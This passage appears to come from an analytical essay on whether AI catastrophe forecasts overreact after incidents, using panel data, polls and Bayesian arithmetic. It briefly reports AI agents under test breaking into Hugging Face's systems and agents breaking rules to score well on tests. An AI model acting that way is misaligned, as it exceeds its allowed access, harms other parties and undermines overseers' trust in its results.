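| UK Covid-19 deaths, April 2020 | Too mild | A record without a comparable pandemic |
| Ebola cases, five months in | Far too severe | Over-extrapolation |
| UK and US output, April 2020 | Too severe within weeks | One rule for ordinary and extreme news |
| Americans' own risk from terrorists, November 2001 | Far too severe within weeks | Fear and ease of recall, plus answers of 50% that meant "don't know" |

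These matches are partly guesswork, because with so many mechanisms it is easy to find one that fits any error after the fact. Slow learning with over-extrapolation has the best support, since Angeletos and colleagues tested it against rival explanations using 50 years of professional forecasts. But they warn that their findings concern ordinary business cycles and may not hold in unusual periods.

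Of the possible explanations, fear has the best experimental evidence among the public and the weakest among professionals, though slow learning could be hiding fear's effect on professionals' early forecasts.

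## What does this imply for AI risk forecasts made after an incident?

People who followed AI closely had reason to raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe only slightly after the incidents of 2026, because they already knew similar incidents were common, while people who had paid little attention had reason to raise theirs more. Nobody can yet tell whether either group overreacted, because no panel of forecasters seems to have published comparable odds from before and after the incidents.

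### Two alarms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an inquiry by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, into the break-in.

The second alarm came on 9 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives." He had worked on training AI models, and his main worry was AI that can improve itself without human help. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his posts drew millions of views. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) led its 15 September issue with how the resignation had drawn public attention to AI risk.

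A forecast from August 2026 came after the first alarm and before the second, so it counts as a crisis forecast for the first but a calm one for the second. The same issue of the newsletter covered the release of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who raised their estimate that week could have been reacting to the resignation, the new model or both.

### Did forecasts jump?

The best forecasts from before the alarms come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or two. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. But the tenth survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's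 *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked about the benefits of AI.

The institute's other series, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), reports the median forecast of catastrophe from four leading AI models. It starts too late to include a forecast from before Coxon resigned. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first AIRO figures, which date from 10 September, the day after the resignation.

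| Event | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI models, 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

Joining the two columns into one series would make the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2050 appear to have tripled over the summer. Nearly all of the gap between the columns concerns AI. Subtracting the AI figure from the figure for any cause leaves about 2.2% for the experts and 2.5% for the models by 2050, though medians don't subtract exactly.

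But the two columns come from different forecasters, and the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a wider spread than the gap between the columns. The models also had information on three more months of AI progress. Their forecast for the next 12 months, made the day after the resignation, was 0.01%, which doesn't look like panic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) should be more useful for the next incident. It runs every week, and each model does its own web research, so alarming news can reach the forecasts within days. However, the ensemble always uses the four highest-scoring eligible models, so its membership will change. If a new model that matched the highest of the four forecasts for 2050 replaced the model with the lowest, the median would rise from 6% to between 6.75% and 7.5% without any news about the risk. Analysts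 should therefore follow each model separately.

How much to trust the level of these forecasts is a separate question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that nobody knows how much of AI systems' skill at ordinary questions carries over to other kinds, and questions about a catastrophe that has never happened are very different from ordinary ones.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus record the date of every forecast, so a question that was open before and after an incident could show a jump in predicted risk. But the group of forecasters also changes, and people drawn in by the headlines can raise the average even if no earlier user changes their mind. A fair test would follow only people who had forecast before the incident.

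### Estimates from insiders

The most quoted numbers of September came from individuals. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), an essay on the fashion for stating a "probability of doom," quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is far above the 2% chance the LEAP experts gave to a much less extreme event, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

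Hubinger's estimate isn't evidence of a jump, however, unless his earlier estimate was lower. Insiders were already giving high estimates before 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute cites one from September 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. The change a year later seems to be that more people heard such numbers.

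The estimate is also nearly impossible to score. Extinction would leave no one to score it, and ten years of survival would favor a forecaster who said 0.1% over one who said 10% by only 1.11 to 1.

Researchers as a group are no easier to track. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The survey recorded a policy preference on a single date. A researcher could favor slowing down because they put the risk at 1% and think even that is too much, or because they put it at 30%.

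### What the polls can show

Opinion polls were taken both before and after the alarms, but most measured how concerned people were, and a person can be very concerned about something they think has a 1% chance of happening.

The longest series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 36% a year later (MarketingProfs), a drop too large for sampling error to explain. It rose during 2025 (YouGov, 2025). Concern was already shifting by several points a year in both directions without any incident like those of 2026, so a rise of similar size after an incident would prove little about the incident's effect.

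Concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same incidents. If those incidents were strong evidence of danger, concern should have risen at least a little among conservatives too, unless they heard less about them. Politics probably explains part of the difference, because the Trump administration had rejected calls to slow down AI.

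It is hard to say how much of that 19-point rise came after July. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned. AI is a technology, so if people answered consistently, no more than 46% of Democrats were then concerned about AI, and some of the rise may have come later. But liberals and Democrats are not the same group, and survey answers are often inconsistent.

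Comparisons between different pollsters are even less reliable. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 30 September, found 73% of Americans concerned about a threat to human survival, which is higher than YouGov's figure even for liberals in the same month. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, so anyone who put the lowest figure first and the highest last would see a 22-point rise that came mostly from the wording.

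In the cleanest repeated survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 American adults the same core questions on AI in February–March and again in June–July. Measuring the effect of September's events would require a third round.

### How far should an incident move a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives how much an incident should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Then an incident occurs that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 13.6%.

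The likelihood ratio of three is a guess, and people who disagree about an incident mostly disagree about that number. It is the probability that such an incident would have happened by now if the danger is real, divided by the probability if it isn't. A forecaster who puts these at 60% and 20% should have lowered their estimate from 5% to 2.6% if the period had passed quietly. People who raise their estimate after every incident but never lower it after a quiet period will end up alarmed even if the world is safe.

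An incident that was very likely whether or not the danger is real should hardly change the forecast. Suppose it had a 95% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 90% chance if it isn't. The incident is then only 1.06 times as likely if the danger is real, so a 5% forecast should rise to 5.3%. A second incident with the same cause should also change the forecast little. Once agents are known to break rules to score well on tests, another case is likely whether or not the danger is real.

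| What happens | Times likelier if the danger is real | Estimate afterwards, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One surprising incident | 3 | 13.6% |
| One incident that was almost certain anyway | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| Two surprising incidents with unrelated causes | 3, then 3 | 32.1% |
| Two incidents with the same cause | 3, then 1.06 | 14.3% |

The July break-in was closer to the kind of incident specialists expected. The Decoder reports that METR had recently published a report documenting dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had reported cases of its own. Anyone who had read METR's report had already made most of the change to their forecast. People who first heard of the problem when the news broke had more to learn, but from the whole set of incidents rather than the break-in alone. Because those incidents share many causes, they are much weaker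 evidence than dozens of independent ones would be.

Specialists who expected many small breaches could still have been surprised by one that reached another company's systems. The right question is then how likely an incident this severe was, and the answer depends partly on why it happened. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the motives behind the worst of them. Until such an investigation is finished, forecasters have to average over the possible causes, some much more worrying than others.

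### What does a resignation tell outsiders?

An insider who quits may know things that outsiders don't, so a resignation is some evidence of danger. But a large industry will produce a few alarmed resignations in any case. Suppose 2,000 people work on advanced AI, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of quitting in public protest if the danger is real and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. The chance of at least one such resignation in a year is then more than 99.9% if the danger is real and about 98% if it isn't. Learning that somebody has resigned therefore raises a 5% estimate that the danger is real to only 5.1%.

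Outsiders would learn much more from the number of resignations. On these assumptions, they should expect ten a year if the danger is real and four if it isn't. A year with ten would raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to about 55%, and a year with four would cut it to about 0.5%. These changes depend entirely on the invented rates and on people deciding independently. If one resignation prompts nine others, the ten together are little stronger evidence than one.

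The millions of views add no new evidence, because they only reflect how many people saw the same piece of evidence. A forecaster who hears about it from twenty sources still has just that one piece.

### A ceiling from the panel's own numbers

The LEAP experts also gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would count as such an event. So if the experts' forecasts are consistent, learning that such an event will happen by 2050 should raise their 2% forecast of catastrophe to no more than 2 divided by 62, or about 3.2%.

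An early event would be more informative. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031, which makes its overall chance by then about 16%. If one did happen by 2031, the 2% chance of catastrophe could rise to about 13% at most, and only if every route to catastrophe started with an early disaster. These figures are rough because they combine medians of different people's answers. But they suggest that an expert who agrees with the panel and jumps from 2% to 20% after a single deadly accident has either changed their mind about something else or overreacted.

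The July break-in fell far short of that threshold, and lesser events are more likely in any period, so the justified change was probably much smaller than either ceiling.

### Forecasts of AI ability have been too low

The record of recent AI predictions points against the view that post-incident forecasts are too alarmist. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

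| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem by about 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous, in September 2026 |

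Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. The usual forecast was therefore even further off.

Much of the error in Todd's early forecasts comes from one uncertainty, so these misses amount to fewer separate observations than they seem to. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the recent faster progress would last, and Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the old slow one. The fast trend continued, so anyone else who doubted it would have been too low on nearly everything.

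### Why that doesn't settle forecasts of harm

Most forecasters, including Todd, badly underestimated what AI could do, but they were about right in expecting it to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Harm from AI is more like economic impact than like a score on a mathematics test, because it depends on who uses the systems, what they connect them to, and how quickly others put up defenses.

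Faster progress still raises the risk. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2% overall, 1% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and 5% if AI by then matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who became certain over the summer that progress would be this rapid should therefore have gone from 2% to 5%, even without any incident or alarm.

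Underestimated progress can justify multiplying this panel's forecast by about 2.5, so some of the rise people blame on frightening headlines may be a correct response to better AI. But going from 2% to 20% is a tenfold increase, and anyone who does so because of test scores needs some further argument.

Some forecasters on the panel also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or limit the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. Those models had already been released, so the order didn't count toward that forecast, but governments had evidently begun to act. A warning may later look too pessimistic because it led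 to rules like these.

The capability forecasts had outcomes within two years, but nobody has a record of harm forecasts to check. An expert who forecast test scores far too low could have put the risk of extinction either far too high or too low, and the evidence so far would look the same.

### Complacency or alarm?

Incidents may correct complacency, because most people paid little attention to AI risk beforehand. In a survey that The Argument reported from 29 May to 3 June 2026, about a quarter of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI as a top issue. The LEAP public gave a 35% chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. If the July break-in made the public more worried about events of that size, it moved their views closer to the experts'. Natural disasters had a similar effect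 on inattentive economists.

The same point applies to experts, because they can be slow to learn. Forecasters in many fields underestimated how severe a crisis would be in its first weeks, and AI forecasters have had reasons to revise upward for two years. A panel whose forecasts barely changed after July might have reacted calmly, or it might be slow to update.

The evidence that attention inflates estimates comes from vivid events that gave people no new information, such as a hurricane that missed them. A widely shared resignation is similar, because it is memorable but adds little to what the person's colleagues had already said. People who give high numbers also get more invitations to speak while the public is frightened, so the estimates readers see after an incident are not a fair sample of what experts believe.

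The arguments for complacency and for inflation mostly concern different forecasts. The public more plausibly underestimates than overestimates the odds of a serious but limited accident. Overestimation is more plausible when people publicly state their odds of extinction for the first time, in the same two weeks as everyone else. There is little evidence either way about a standing panel of experts who answer in private, but the forecasting institute could collect it cheaply.

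### Asking the same people again

The first requirement is to ask the same people the same question before and after an incident. LEAP has done this for another subject. Its eighth survey, described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the risk questions of May and June 2026 would give the first real before-and-after comparison for the year's incidents, though after several months it would also reflect everything else that has happened.

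A panel can still separate fear of AI from surprise at its progress, because LEAP asked experts for the risk under a fixed pace of progress. If their forecast for a world of rapid progress has stayed at 5% while their overall forecast has risen, they now expect faster progress. If the 5% has risen, they now think that AI of a given ability is more dangerous, which is the change an incident like July's could justify.

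The wording of the questions has to stay the same too. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a LEAP report after a reader showed that one question had asked people to predict others' answers rather than state their own beliefs. Small changes don't always matter. In 2023 YouGov changed the order of its questions on AI and human extinction, asking first how likely extinction was from any cause, and got roughly the same result. But nobody can know in advance which changes are harmless. Pollsters should also ask for a probability as well as a level of concern.

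### Dates and control questions

Every forecast should include its date, the event that prompted the question, and other news from the same weeks, such as the release of a new model. A 10% risk estimate from experts means something different if the survey was commissioned the week after a break-in than if it was planned a year earlier.

Surveys should include at least one risk that the incident can't have changed. A question about catastrophe from any cause doesn't qualify, because it includes AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the causes of human extinction that Americans most often named among the likeliest were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). AI could plausibly make a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely, so neither is a clean control. An asteroid strike, another option on that list, is much better. If a panel doubles its odds of an AI catastrophe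 after an incident and also raises its odds of an asteroid strike by half, mood probably raised both by half, which leaves only a further rise of about a third for the incident to explain.

The panel should then answer again, perhaps after three months and after a year. If forecasts of AI catastrophe fall back with no reassuring news in between, as firms' extra cash holdings did after a nearby hurricane, the first rise was probably too large. Each forecaster should give a reason for any change, to separate justified reductions, such as those made after reading a thorough investigation, from those made because news coverage faded. One incident can't establish a pattern, so the exercise is only worth starting if someone will repeat it after later incidents.

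### Scenarios and advance commitments

Scenario figures need clear labels, especially in the weeks after an incident. The LEAP experts' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5%, but it was 10% in the scenario of rapid progress. A frightened or hurried writer will tend to quote the 10% without its condition. Readers can also make the reverse mistake and dismiss a central forecast as a worst case. *AI 2027*, a well-known story of very fast AI progress, is easy to misread this way. It was written as the most likely course of events, and Todd reports that things have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as it described.

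Forecasters can also write down in advance how much each type of event would change their estimate. Someone whose estimate is 5% might commit to the following for the coming year.

| What the year brings | Chance if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No serious incident | 20% | 35% | 2.9% |
| Break-ins like July's, but nothing worse | 60% | 60% | 5% |
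| An AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 20% | 5% | 17.4% |

The two middle columns must each add up to 100%, so the forecaster has to say what a quiet year would mean. The estimates in the last column, weighted by how likely each outcome is, average 5%. If every row raises the estimate, the forecaster has either made a mistake or already believes the risk is higher than 5% and should say so now.

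Other people may fill in the table differently, but they will then be disagreeing about specific numbers. After the next break-in, a forecaster who wrote 5% for that row and now wants to say 15% will have to explain what was different about this break-in.
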